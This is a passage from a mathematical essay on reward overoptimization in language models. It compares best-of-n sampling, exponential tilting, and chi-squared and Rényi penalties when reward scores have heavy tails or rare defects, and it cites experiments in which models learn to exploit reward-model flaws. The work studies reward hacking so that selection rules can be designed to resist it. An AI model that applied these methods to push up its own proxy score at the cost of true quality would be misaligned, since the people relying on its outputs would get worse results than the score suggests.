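
Chi-squared weights temper high scores because they grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. With β = 1 and t = 0, an output that scores 8 gets 8 times the weight of one that scores 1, and an output that scores 80 gets 80 times the weight. Under exponential tilting with β = 1, the corresponding factors are about 1,100 and 2 × 10³⁴. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation in the chi-squared formula with limiting the influence of extreme scores, but the truncation removes outputs that score below t, so it would remove the highest-scoring outputs last.

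Neither ratio has an upper bound that holds for all scores. If the scores lie between 0 and R, the exponential ratio can come close to exp(R/β) for a rare output at the top, while the chi-squared ratio is at most 1 + R/β. (The base mean of max(U − t, 0) is β, and it is at least the mean score minus t. Since the scores are nonnegative, t is at least −β.) At R/β = 10, the two bounds are about 22,000 and 11. Multiplying all scores by ten at the same β raises them to e¹⁰⁰ and 101, while the bound for best-of-64 remains 64.

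Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties because they wanted to train a model directly on preference pairs. That method infers each output's score from its density ratio, which is impossible when the ratio is zero, because every score below the cut-off gives the same ratio. Adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty gives weights that solve w + ln w = (U − t)/β, with a new constant t. These weights are close to linear for high scores, and for low scores they shrink exponentially without reaching zero. The largest ratio still grows only like 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor.

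### When the weights exist

Exponential weights need a finite Z, the mean of exp(U/β). If U has a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite for every penalty strength β, because Z is at least exp(x/β)·P(U > x) for any x, and by the definition of a heavy tail this lower bound goes to infinity with x. In the borderline case of an exponential tail, P(U > x) = e^(−x/s), the weights exist only if β is greater than the scale s. For Gaussian scores, the weights always exist, and tilting shifts the distribution up by σ²/β without changing its shape.

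Chi-squared weights require weaker conditions than exponential weights. A finite mean is enough to compute the cut-off and normalize the weights. The resulting distribution has a finite chi-squared divergence from π₀ only if the base mean of max(U − t, 0)² is also finite, which is a condition on the second moment of the upper tail. Log-normal scores meet it, as do Weibull scores with any exponent and Pareto scores with an exponent above 2. If the second moment is infinite, the penalized objective has no finite maximum, since a developer can always increase it by raising the score at which the linear weights stop. At a general order α, the condition is a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), so order 4 requires only a finite moment of order 4/3.

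A real language model has finitely many outputs, so every moment is finite and both sets of weights exist. Where Z is infinite in the idealized model, the real model's exponential weights are extremely sensitive to the highest score. With β = 1, an output with base probability 10⁻¹² has more than half of the probability in the exponentially tilted distribution if it outscores every other output by 28 points.

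### The gain that a KL budget allows

*Best-of-Tails* points out that how far rare, extreme scores dominate depends on both the weighting function and the tail of the scores. To compare the rules, we can fix a divergence budget and calculate how far the mean proxy score can rise. All the theoretical limits from here on concern U alone. They hold however U divides into quality and error, so a large gain may be real improvement, pure error or a mixture. For true quality, the relative weight of the tails matters. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that best-of-n can keep improving under heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the tail.

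With light tails, a KL budget limits the gain. The identity for exponential tilting implies that for any π and any β,

E_π[U] ≤ β·KL(π‖π₀) + β ln Z.

Scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the mean of exp(λ(U − μ)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, where μ is the base mean. In that case β ln Z is at most μ + σ²/(2β). Choosing the β that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

E_π[U] − μ ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

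Mroueh states this limit for every policy, including best-of-n, and stresses that no algorithm can beat it. Exponential tilting of Gaussian scores reaches it exactly. For somewhat fatter, "sub-gamma" tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. The exponential distribution shows where that term comes from. If scores are exponentially distributed with mean 1, raising the mean by g requires a KL divergence of at least g − ln(1 + g) nats, so the gain is nearly proportional to the divergence when the divergence is large.

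Some researchers take Gaussian tails as a working assumption. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) models the top of the score distribution as Gaussian, based on histograms of 5,000 scores each for partial answers to competition mathematics problems. Samples of that size contain little information about outputs rarer than one in 5,000.

With heavy tails, a KL budget does not limit the gain. Kwa and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite mean, some distribution has an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. For a target c and a threshold t larger than c, their construction gives total probability c/t to scores above t and the rest to scores below it, keeping the base proportions within each part. The density ratio therefore takes only two values.

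The mean rises because the construction moves a probability of c/t − P(U > t) from below the threshold t to above it. With the base mean set to zero, scores above t average more than t and scores below it average less than zero, so the gain exceeds c − t·P(U > t). Because the base mean is finite, t·P(U > t) goes to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least c in the limit.

The KL divergence comes almost entirely from the upper part, which contributes at most

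(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)).

Under a heavy tail, ln(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this expression goes to zero.

For a Pareto tail with exponent 2, where P(U > x) = 1/x² for x > 1 and the base mean is 2, setting c = 10 gives the following values.

| Threshold t | P(U > t) before | P(U > t) after | Density ratio above t | Rise in mean score | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
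| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 19.8 | 0.60 | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 | 100 |

The gain is about 20 instead of 10 because Pareto scores above t average 2t. From the first row to the last, the KL divergence falls by a factor of almost 4,000 while the gain hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues also plot a version for a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. They set the probability above t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, so the mean grows without limit while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

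The result for scores also holds for language models, because any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities, and the KL divergence summed over the tokens equals the divergence between the distributions over texts. Kwa and colleagues also prove the converse, that when the tails are light, a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded mean score, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

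Theorem 1 proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds them depends on training dynamics. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that the Starling 7B reward model scores highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 7B-chat. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats and raise the mean score by less than 0.03. For that reward model and search method, the high scores were much too rare and too small for the construction to work.

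### The gain that a chi-squared budget allows

In the Pareto table the chi-squared divergence stays near 100 while KL vanishes. For large t, the construction has a chi-squared divergence of roughly

c² / (t² · P(U > t)).

With a Pareto exponent of 3, the chi-squared divergence is c²·t, which grows as the threshold t moves further out. With an exponent of 1.5, it is c²/√t, which shrinks as t grows, so a chi-squared budget fails in the same way as a KL budget. The behavior changes at an exponent of 2, which is also where the variance becomes infinite.

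A short calculation gives the general limit. The rise in the mean score is the base mean of (w − 1)(U − μ), since the ratios average to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of the first factor times that of the second:

E_π[U] − μ ≤ √(χ² · Var(U)).

The variance here is that of the scores under π₀. This is another change of measure, of the kind *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) studies for several divergences. Statisticians also use this technique for heavy-tailed losses. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) presents a guarantee for learning algorithms that assumes only a finite variance and uses the chi-squared divergence instead of the usual KL.

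Chi-squared weights reach this limit as long as the cut-off removes no outputs, because w − 1 is then proportional to U − μ. Once the cut-off removes outputs, the best achievable gain drops below the limit.

The guarantee holds for every distribution with finite variance, heavy-tailed or not, so it rules out Theorem 1's construction for log-normal scores and for Pareto scores with an exponent above 2. The gain it allows can still be very large, because it rises with the square root of the variance, which a few enormous scores inflate.

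Zhang and colleagues prove a different limit for sub-Weibull scores with tail parameter θ. For any policy, the gain is at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the scale of the scores, D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α above 1, and c is a constant that depends on α and θ. At order 2 the divergence is ln(1 + χ²), so this limit grows as a power of a logarithm of χ² while the variance limit grows as its square root. For large budgets Zhang and colleagues' limit is eventually the tighter one, but it doesn't cover Pareto tails, and its constants are large.

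### How the highest of n scores grows

Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), so the variance limit gives

mean of the highest score − μ ≤ σ · (n−1)/√(2n−1).

Hartley and David, and separately Gumbel, published this inequality in 1954, and *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics* (2020) restates it. For large n, the bound grows like σ√(n/2). Equality holds if the score at rank u is proportional to u^(n−1), which gives a distribution that runs from 0 to a fixed maximum. So even a bounded score can reach the limit at one particular n, but whether the gain keeps growing as n increases depends on the tail.

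For sub-Gaussian scores, Mroueh's upper bound on the gain is √(2σ²(ln n − (n−1)/n)) when evaluated at the KL divergence of best-of-n. At n = 100 this is 2.7 standard deviations, and the exact gain for Gaussian scores is 2.5.

For a Weibull tail, P(U > x) = e^(−x^θ), the highest of n scores grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). A single draw exceeds (ln n)^(1/θ) with probability 1/n, so at least one of n draws exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is always more than 63 percent. The mean of the highest score is therefore at least 0.63·(ln n)^(1/θ). Zhang and colleagues use this argument to show that the rate in their upper bound is the best possible. With θ = ½, the rate is (ln n)².

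That upper limit describes how fast the gain can grow, but it is too loose to predict the gain's size. For θ = ½ and n = 100, the constants in Zhang and colleagues' proofs give a limit of roughly 3,000, while the exact gain is 26.5.

A Pareto tail replaces the logarithm with a power of n. If P(U > x) = x^(−ν) for x above 1, the score at rank u is (1 − u)^(−1/ν). Its mean under the best-of-n density is

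∫₀¹ (1 − u)^(−1/ν) · n·u^(n−1) du ≈ Γ(1 − 1/ν) · n^(1/ν),

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. The formula requires ν above 1, since otherwise even a single draw has an infinite mean. For ν = 2 and n = 100, Γ(½) is 1.77 and √100 is 10, so the mean of the highest score is about 17.7, at a KL divergence of 3.6 nats.

*Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) derives an upper bound on the expected maximum without the gamma function, ν/(ν−1) · n^(1/ν), by summing the probabilities that each draw exceeds a given level. Here the bound is 20, which is also the mean of the top one percent of base scores. No rule with a density ratio of at most 100 can have a mean above 20.

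The mean is higher than the score a typical run returns. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), which studies repeated small changes made to please an automated reviewer, gives the median of the highest of n Pareto scores as (1 − 2^(−1/n))^(−1/ν), which is 12.0 in this example. About one run in a hundred returns a score above 100, and these runs raise the mean.

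The next table compares the exact gain of best-of-100 with the largest gain any distribution could have at the same KL divergence, and with the variance limit at the same chi-squared divergence of 49. Each gain is the increase over the base mean, in that distribution's own units.

| Score distribution | Best-of-100 | Any rule, same KL | Variance limit, same chi-squared | Best-of-10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
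| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Weibull, exponent ½ | 26.5 | no limit | 31.4 | 95 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 15.7 | no limit | no limit | 175 |

For light tails, best-of-100 achieves most of the gain that a KL divergence of 3.6 nats allows. For heavy tails, its gain is finite, although a KL limit alone would allow an arbitrarily large one. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the KL divergence to 8.2 nats and multiplies the gain by 1.5 for Gaussian scores and by 11 for Pareto scores. The Weibull distribution gives the largest gain at n = 100, and the Pareto does at n = 10,000.

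Another construction by Zhang and colleagues shows that the number of draws, rather than the KL divergence, limits the mean score here. Their selector returns the highest of n Weibull draws with probability c/ln n and a random draw otherwise. As n grows, the KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the scores stays bounded, but the mean score grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ − 1), which is ln n when θ = ½. Someone who diluted best-of-n this way could therefore stay within a fixed KL budget and still raise the mean score without limit by drawing more samples.

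### Training with a Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea in training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on chat dialogues. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, using scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. The objective was the mean score minus β = 1 times the Rényi divergence, at each order from 1 (KL) to 10. Every ten steps, they evaluated the model on 128 held-out prompts, using a stronger reward model to estimate true quality. They call this model's score the gold reward and never used it in training.

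Open reward models tend to have light tails, so Zhang and colleagues transformed the proxy scores to make the tail heavy. They raised the absolute value of each score to the power κ and kept its sign, with κ equal to 1, 6, 8 or 10. If the original scores are sub-Gaussian, the new ones are sub-Weibull with θ = 2/κ, which is ¼ at κ = 8. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it would not change the output of best-of-n.

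At κ above 1, the runs with a KL penalty showed overoptimization. The proxy score kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and then leveled off. Zhang and colleagues report these results mainly as curves. Their numerical evidence on the tails is the average of exp(t·U). In the KL run, this average at t = −0.4 was 1.8 before the transformation with κ = 8 and about 5.8 million after it. Because a negative t gives weight to very low scores, the increase confirms a heavy lower tail but gives little information about the upper one.

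The comparison between KL and the higher orders also doesn't control for the strength of the penalty. The Rényi divergence never decreases with the order, so β = 1 is a stronger penalty at order 10 than at order 1. Part of the difference could come from holding the model closer to its starting point, and a KL run with a larger β would have tested this. A second experiment added Weibull noise with exponents from 0.2 to 0.5 to the scores, and the gold reward again leveled off without collapsing. That experiment covered only orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and had no KL run for comparison, so it's unclear whether the Rényi penalty prevented a collapse.

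In a third experiment, the extreme scores came from flaws in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for token sequences that it scores highly, whether or not they form sensible text. The reward model received only the response tokens, not the prompt. Training used 5,000 prompts with eight responses each, and either a KL penalty or a Rényi penalty of order 2 or 4. Under KL, the attacked model's score kept climbing while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Under both Rényi penalties, the two scores rose together and flattened out. This is the more relevant test because nobody had altered the scores to make their tail heavy. However, it again used only β = 1, and it measured quality with another reward model, which may have its own flaws.

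## Comparing the three rules when one output in a thousand has an absurd score

Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs at exactly their true quality, and the scores of these ordinary outputs follow a standard normal distribution. The remaining share, δ = 0.001, triggers a defect in the model. Each of these faulty outputs has a true quality of −3, worse than almost any ordinary output, but a proxy score of about s, far above the ordinary range. The faulty scores differ slightly, so there are no ties and the formulas for the KL and chi-squared divergence of best-of-n are exact. The figures for this invented case are calculated from the density ratios of the three rules, not taken from an experiment.

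### How often each rule returns a faulty output

Best-of-n returns a faulty output whenever at least one of its n draws is faulty. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for 16 draws when δ is 0.001.

For exponential tilting, let a be the probability of returning a faulty output. Tilting keeps the ordinary scores normal but shifts their mean from 0 to 1/β. The KL divergence from the base distribution is then

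a ln(a/δ) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − δ)) + (1 − a)/(2β²).

The first two terms come from moving probability between the faulty and ordinary groups, and the third comes from favoring better outputs within the ordinary group. When s is very large, even a weak tilt greatly multiplies the faulty group's probability, so 1/β must be very small and the third term is close to zero. Setting the first two terms equal to 1.84 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-16, gives a = 0.36.

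Chi-squared weights also treat all ordinary outputs almost alike when s is very large. Their chi-squared divergence is

χ² = (a − δ)² / (δ(1 − δ)),

and setting it to best-of-16's value of 7.26 gives a = 0.086.

| n | Best-of-n | Exponential tilting, same KL | Chi-squared weights, same chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 36% | 8.6% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 56% | 18% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 90% | 72% |

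When its KL divergence matches that of best-of-16, exponential tilting returns a faulty output about 23 times as often as best-of-16. At n = 1,024, all three rules return a faulty output more than half the time, and the choice of rule matters much less.

### Changing the size of the error

In the next table, n is still 16 and the faulty outputs have a specific score. As before, exponential tilting matches best-of-16 in KL, and chi-squared weights match it in chi-squared divergence.

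| s | Rule | Chance of a faulty output | Mean quality if ordinary | Mean true quality overall | Mean proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.9 |
| 10 | Exponential | 34% | 0.64 | −0.59 | 3.8 |
| 10 | Chi-squared | 5.3% | 1.63 | 1.38 | 2.1 |
| 50 | Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 1.77 | 1.69 | 2.5 |
| 50 | Exponential | 36% | 0.13 | −1.00 | 18 |
| 50 | Chi-squared | 7.9% | 1.07 | 0.75 | 4.9 |
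| 500 | Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 1.77 | 1.69 | 9.7 |
| 500 | Exponential | 36% | 0.01 | −1.07 | 180 |
| 500 | Chi-squared | 8.6% | 0.19 | −0.09 | 43 |

The base distribution has a mean true quality of almost zero. Best-of-16 improves on it by the same amount in all three cases, because a faulty output with a score of 10 already outranks every ordinary output that is likely to appear. The mean proxy score of best-of-16 still rises with s, because the selected output is occasionally a faulty one.

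The size of an error affects best-of-n only until the faulty output ranks first. With 1,024 draws, the chance of returning a faulty output is 16 percent at s = 3, where good ordinary outputs often score higher, and 62 percent at s = 4. For much larger s, it stays at 64 percent.

As s grows, most of the loss from exponential tilting is among the ordinary outputs. Without the faulty group, a KL of 1.84 nats would raise true quality by 1.92, more than the 1.77 that best-of-16 achieves. With the faulty group, almost all of that KL goes into making faulty outputs more likely, and at s = 500 the tilt hardly distinguishes a good ordinary answer from a bad one. Chi-squared weights work well when the error is 10 but lose most of their selectivity by 500.

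(The figure of 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the simple upper bound √(2 ln n), which is 2.35 here.)

Holding the divergence fixed protects the two score-based rules from part of the damage, because β has to increase with s. A developer who chose β before discovering the defect would not have that protection. At β = 1, exponential tilting returns a faulty output 93 percent of the time when s is 10, and almost always when s is 50. With chi-squared weights and the same β, the rate is 1.1 percent at s = 10, 5.1 percent at s = 50 and 50 percent at s = 500.

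### The comparison depends on which divergence is held equal

For very large s, exponential and chi-squared weights lead to the same distribution. Both multiply the probability of the faulty group by some factor and leave the ordinary outputs in nearly their original proportions. The difference between 36 and 8.6 percent therefore comes entirely from which divergence is held equal. Either rule would return a faulty output 36 percent of the time at a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, and 8.6 percent of the time at a chi-squared divergence of 7.26.

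Giving probability a to a group with base probability δ adds roughly a·ln(a/δ) to the KL divergence and a²/δ to the chi-squared divergence, and requires a density ratio of a/δ. These three quantities differ more as the group gets rarer. The table shows how much probability the faulty group can have under each limit, and repeats the calculation for a group a thousand times rarer.

| Quantity equal to that of best-of-16 | δ = 1 in 1,000 | δ = 1 in 1,000,000 |
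|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (1.84 nats) | 36% | 17% |
| Chi-squared divergence (7.26) | 8.6% | 0.27% |
| Rényi divergence of order 4 (2.33 nats) | 3.2% | 0.018% |
| Largest density ratio (16) | 1.6% | 0.0016% |

Making the defect a thousand times rarer cuts the risk from best-of-16 by a factor of a thousand, but only halves the risk from exponential tilting at the same KL. Removing 99.9 percent of the faulty outputs would help very little if the remaining ones had large enough scores and training reached the KL optimum.

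Best-of-n meets all of these limits. Zhang and colleagues state this as a rule for choosing n: if n is at most e^ε, the Rényi divergence of best-of-n is at most ε at every order above 1. For example, a budget of 3 nats allows up to 20 draws.

If the three rules instead have the same largest density ratio, they return faulty outputs about equally often but improve ordinary outputs by different amounts. With the ratio capped at 16 and s = 10, the mean quality of ordinary outputs rises by 0.28 with exponential tilting, 1.03 with chi-squared weights, and 1.77 with best-of-16. At s = 500, the gains from exponential tilting and chi-squared weights shrink to 0.006 and 0.03.

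The formula for the weights matters when the error is moderate. At s = 10, exponential tilting set to the same chi-squared divergence as best-of-16 returns a faulty output 8.5 percent of the time and raises ordinary quality by 0.46. Chi-squared weights return a faulty output 5.3 percent of the time and raise ordinary quality by 1.63, because their cut-off removes the weaker ordinary outputs and their linear increase gives a score of 10 less weight than exponential tilting does.

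Best-of-16 does best in all of these comparisons, but the example assumes that an extreme score is always a mistake. If the one output in a thousand were a brilliant answer that deserved its score, exponential tilting would do better, returning it 36 percent of the time compared with 1.6 percent for best-of-16. A cap on the density ratio limits how often a rule returns rare outputs, whether or not they deserve their high scores.

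### Tilting on ranks instead of scores

Exponential tilting does poorly in this example because it uses raw scores. Suppose a developer first replaces each score with its rank u and then tilts, so that the weights are proportional to exp(u/β). The ranks are uniform under the base distribution, and for small β the KL divergence is very nearly ln(1/β) − 1. Matching the KL divergence of best-of-16 requires 1/β = 17.0, and the chance of a faulty output is then 1.7 percent, compared with 36 percent when the weights use the raw score. The chance rises to 6.3 percent for n = 64 and 64 percent for n = 1,024, almost the same as for best-of-n itself.

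*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for "Best-of-Poisson", a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples. When scores are uniform, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is negligibly larger than that of exponential tilting with the same mean score.

The two density ratios in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) are equal for every output only if U is β(n−1) ln u plus a constant, where u is the output's rank. Sessa and colleagues also used the logarithm of the rank to interpret best-of-n as exponential tilting.

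The faulty outputs still rank highest on either scale, so a rule that concentrates on the top thousandth of the ranking will return them.

### Protection ends well before n reaches 1/δ

The chance that best-of-n returns a faulty output is close to nδ while nδ is small. It reaches 63 percent at n = 1/δ, or 1,000 draws in the example, and approaches certainty as n grows further.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for true quality that lies within a range of width R. Take two reward models whose calibration curves agree everywhere except in the top δ of ranks. The mean true quality that best-of-n achieves with one differs from what it achieves with the other by at most

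R · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) ≤ R·nδ.

For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, R is 1, so a defect in the top thousandth of ranks can change accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points at n = 16, 6.2 at n = 64, and 64 at n = 1,024. The first expression is exact when the two curves differ by R throughout the top δ, for example if one reward model ranks only correct answers there and the other only wrong ones.

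The proof of the same bound for random scoring errors compares two reward models that score the same n draws. The second model mis-scores each draw with probability δ. It mis-scores none of them with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, in which case both models select the same output. Otherwise the two selected outputs differ in quality by at most R. The bound requires no condition on the errors themselves, which may be huge, heavy-tailed or dependent on quality. Halving the error rate doubles the number of draws for which the bound stays below a given level.

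The same bound makes a rare defect hard to notice. Finding no problem at n = 16 is weak evidence about n = 1,024, because even the worst possible defect in the highest-scoring thousandth of outputs would barely have changed the result. Gui and colleagues show that a trial with any finite number of draws cannot guarantee that quality will keep rising with more draws.

In the worked example, true quality starts to fall long before n reaches 1,000. Going from 64 draws to 128 raises the mean quality of ordinary winners from 2.34 to 2.59, but it also raises the chance of a faulty winner from 6.2 to 12 percent, and a faulty winner is more than five units worse than an ordinary one. Mean true quality therefore peaks at 2.01 near n = 70 and drops to 1.92 at n = 128. By n = 720 the whole gain from selection is gone, and at n = 1,024 the mean is −0.76. The proxy score rises throughout. In this example,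 "well below 1/δ" therefore means less than about a tenth of 1/δ, and the fraction would be smaller if faulty outputs did more harm.

The 1/δ threshold applies to rare faulty outputs that outrank everything else. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* analyzes the opposite situation, where wrong answers are common and none has an absurd score, but their scores are more spread out than those of correct answers. If both groups have Gaussian scores and correct answers have the higher mean, best-of-n at first favors the correct ones. The highest wrong score overtakes the highest correct one at roughly

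n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

When the means are one unit apart, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. The shares of correct and wrong answers don't appear in the formula, so making wrong answers somewhat rarer does little to delay the crossover. The formula is a first approximation of where the two maxima cross, and accuracy may peak at a different n.

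### Exponential weights within a finite pool

So far, exponential tilting has meant reweighting the whole base distribution. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, because its normalizing constant is an average over every possible output. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a practical approximation. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs from the base model and returns one of them at random, choosing output i with probability

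exp(Uᵢ/β) / (exp(U₁/β) + … + exp(Uₙ/β)).

As β goes to zero this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β goes to infinity it becomes a single draw from the base model. For a fixed β, it approaches the full exponential tilt as n grows.

The density ratio of an output y is n times the average probability of choosing y from a pool that contains it and n − 1 other random draws:

w(y) = n · E[ exp(U(y)/β) / (exp(U(y)/β) + sum of the other n − 1 weights) ].

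The fraction is never above 1, so the ratio is never above n, as for any rule that returns one of n draws.

With s = 500 and strength β = 79, the full tilt has the same KL as best-of-16 and returns a faulty output 36 percent of the time. A faulty output then has about 560 times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Pool size | Soft best-of-n, β = 79 | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 5.6% | 6.2% |
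| 1,024 | 28% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 35% | above 99.9% |
| Whole base distribution | 36% | 100% |

In small pools, the chance of selecting a faulty output depends almost entirely on whether the pool contains one. In very large pools, it depends on β, and soft best-of-n is much safer than best-of-n. The full tilt can therefore be far riskier than the same weights applied to 16 candidates, so neither risk is a reliable estimate of the other.

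How large must the pool be before the two agree? The proposers of soft best-of-n prove that

KL(full tilt ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ ln(1 + CV²/n),

where CV is the coefficient of variation of exp(U/β) under the base distribution, its standard deviation divided by its mean. CV² equals the full tilt's chi-squared divergence from the base distribution. The bound therefore becomes small only when n is much larger than that divergence.

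In the example, the full tilt has a KL of 1.84 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 129. The bound is 2.2 nats at n = 16 and 0.12 at n = 1,024. The true values are about 0.86 and 0.014, so the bound is loose here, although its 1/n rate cannot be improved in general. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. The numerator is about 5,500 at β = 0.1 and about 120 million at β = 0.05, so with a strong tilt, the bound cannot usefully guarantee closeness to the full distribution at any practical pool size.

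When the tail is strictly heavy, the full tilt does not exist, so soft best-of-n cannot converge to it as n grows, but it still works at any fixed n.

A finite pool also limits the distance from the base distribution. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that soft best-of-n never has a larger KL divergence from the base distribution than the full tilt with the same β. This holds whenever the full tilt's KL is finite, even if the scores have no upper limit. An earlier bound in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) requires bounded scores and depends only on n, β and the range of scores, not on how rare the high-scoring outputs are.

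Phan and colleagues also give an upper bound that users can estimate from the scores alone. The bound is ln n minus the entropy of the n selection probabilities, averaged over pools. It exceeds the full tilt's KL by less than ln 2 (0.69 nats) at any pool size.

However, a small KL divergence does little to limit faulty outputs when they are rare. Soft best-of-16 with β = 79 is 0.03 nats from the base distribution, yet it returns faulty outputs almost as often as best-of-16, which is 1.84 nats away. It also loses nearly all of best-of-16's improvement in ordinary outputs. Lowering β raises that improvement toward 1.77, and the chance of a faulty output cannot rise above 1.6 percent.

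Softening the choice is a poor defense against absurd scores. To halve the chance that a faulty output in a pool of 16 wins, its weight must fall to the combined weight of the other 15. With s = 500, this requires β = 185, and the rule then hardly distinguishes among ordinary outputs.

Softening can help more when the errors are moderate or when ranks replace the scores. With ranks, a faulty output scores barely higher than a good ordinary one, so a softened choice can pass over the top-ranked output without becoming almost random. Aminian and colleagues tested softening on a one-billion-parameter model's answers to safety-related prompts. They converted each reward model's scores to ranks using 256 answers per prompt and had a language model judge how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline,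 although the differences were only a few hundredths on a normalized scale.

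## Working out how much true quality survives as n grows

A cap on the density ratio limits how often best-of-n returns a bad output. It does not tell a user how much better the winner is than a random draw. That depends on the calibration curve Q(u), through the integral that gives mean true quality under best-of-n:

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

For large n, what matters is the shape of Q near u = 1.

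### What one more draw adds

Suppose a user has n draws and adds another. The new draw changes the result only if it outranks the current winner. For any rank u, the current winner lies below u and the new draw above it with probability uⁿ(1 − u). Gui and colleagues use this to write the value of the extra draw as a weighted sum of all the small rises and falls in Q:

change in mean true quality = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

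The weights on the slope of the calibration curve Q are never negative, so an extra draw can lower mean true quality only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the effect of going from 99 draws to 100 depends mostly on the slope of Q around rank 0.99.

Best-of-n averages Q over ranks, which can smooth out dips in Q. Gui and colleagues prove that mean quality, plotted against n, has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, mean quality does the same, and once an extra draw fails to raise it, no later draw will. A fall in Q at the highest ranks always lowers mean quality eventually, because mean quality approaches the value of Q at those ranks as n grows.

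The identity also holds for an average over many prompts, with Q averaged in the same way. The average can have several peaks even if each prompt has only one, for example when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late.

### Three limits for independent errors

A score can be very high either because the output is very good or because the error is very large. Gui and colleagues work out which explanation is more likely when V is bounded and the error is independent of V.

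Take two outputs with the same high score s, one of which is better by one unit of true quality. The better output needs an error one unit smaller to reach s. If the logarithm of the error's density falls with slope λ in that region, the smaller error is e^λ times as likely. Among outputs that score s, the distribution of V is therefore the base distribution reweighted by e^(λV), and its mean is

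m(λ) = E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

with both averages under π₀. If V is 0 or 1 with equal chance, m(λ) is e^λ/(1 + e^λ). What matters in the limit is the slope λ at very large errors.

For a Gaussian error the slope keeps growing. Each extra unit of error lowers the likelihood by a larger factor, so at extreme scores only the best outputs remain plausible and mean quality approaches the best attainable value. For a Laplace error of scale b the slope stays at 1/b, so an extreme score is no more informative than a fairly high one and mean quality levels off at m(1/b). For heavier tails the slope shrinks to zero. An extra unit of error then barely lowers the likelihood, so an extreme score carries almost no information about V and mean quality returns to m(0), the base mean.

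The next table applies this to an answer that is right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0) with equal chance.

| Error | Slope at a large error t | Limit of mean quality | Mean quality at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | t | 1 | 0.97 |
| Laplace, b = 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 4/t | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The Laplace case gets within 0.001 of its plateau by 20 draws, so further draws add almost nothing. The Gaussian case keeps improving as n grows, but slowly. Gui and colleagues show that its share of wrong winners shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

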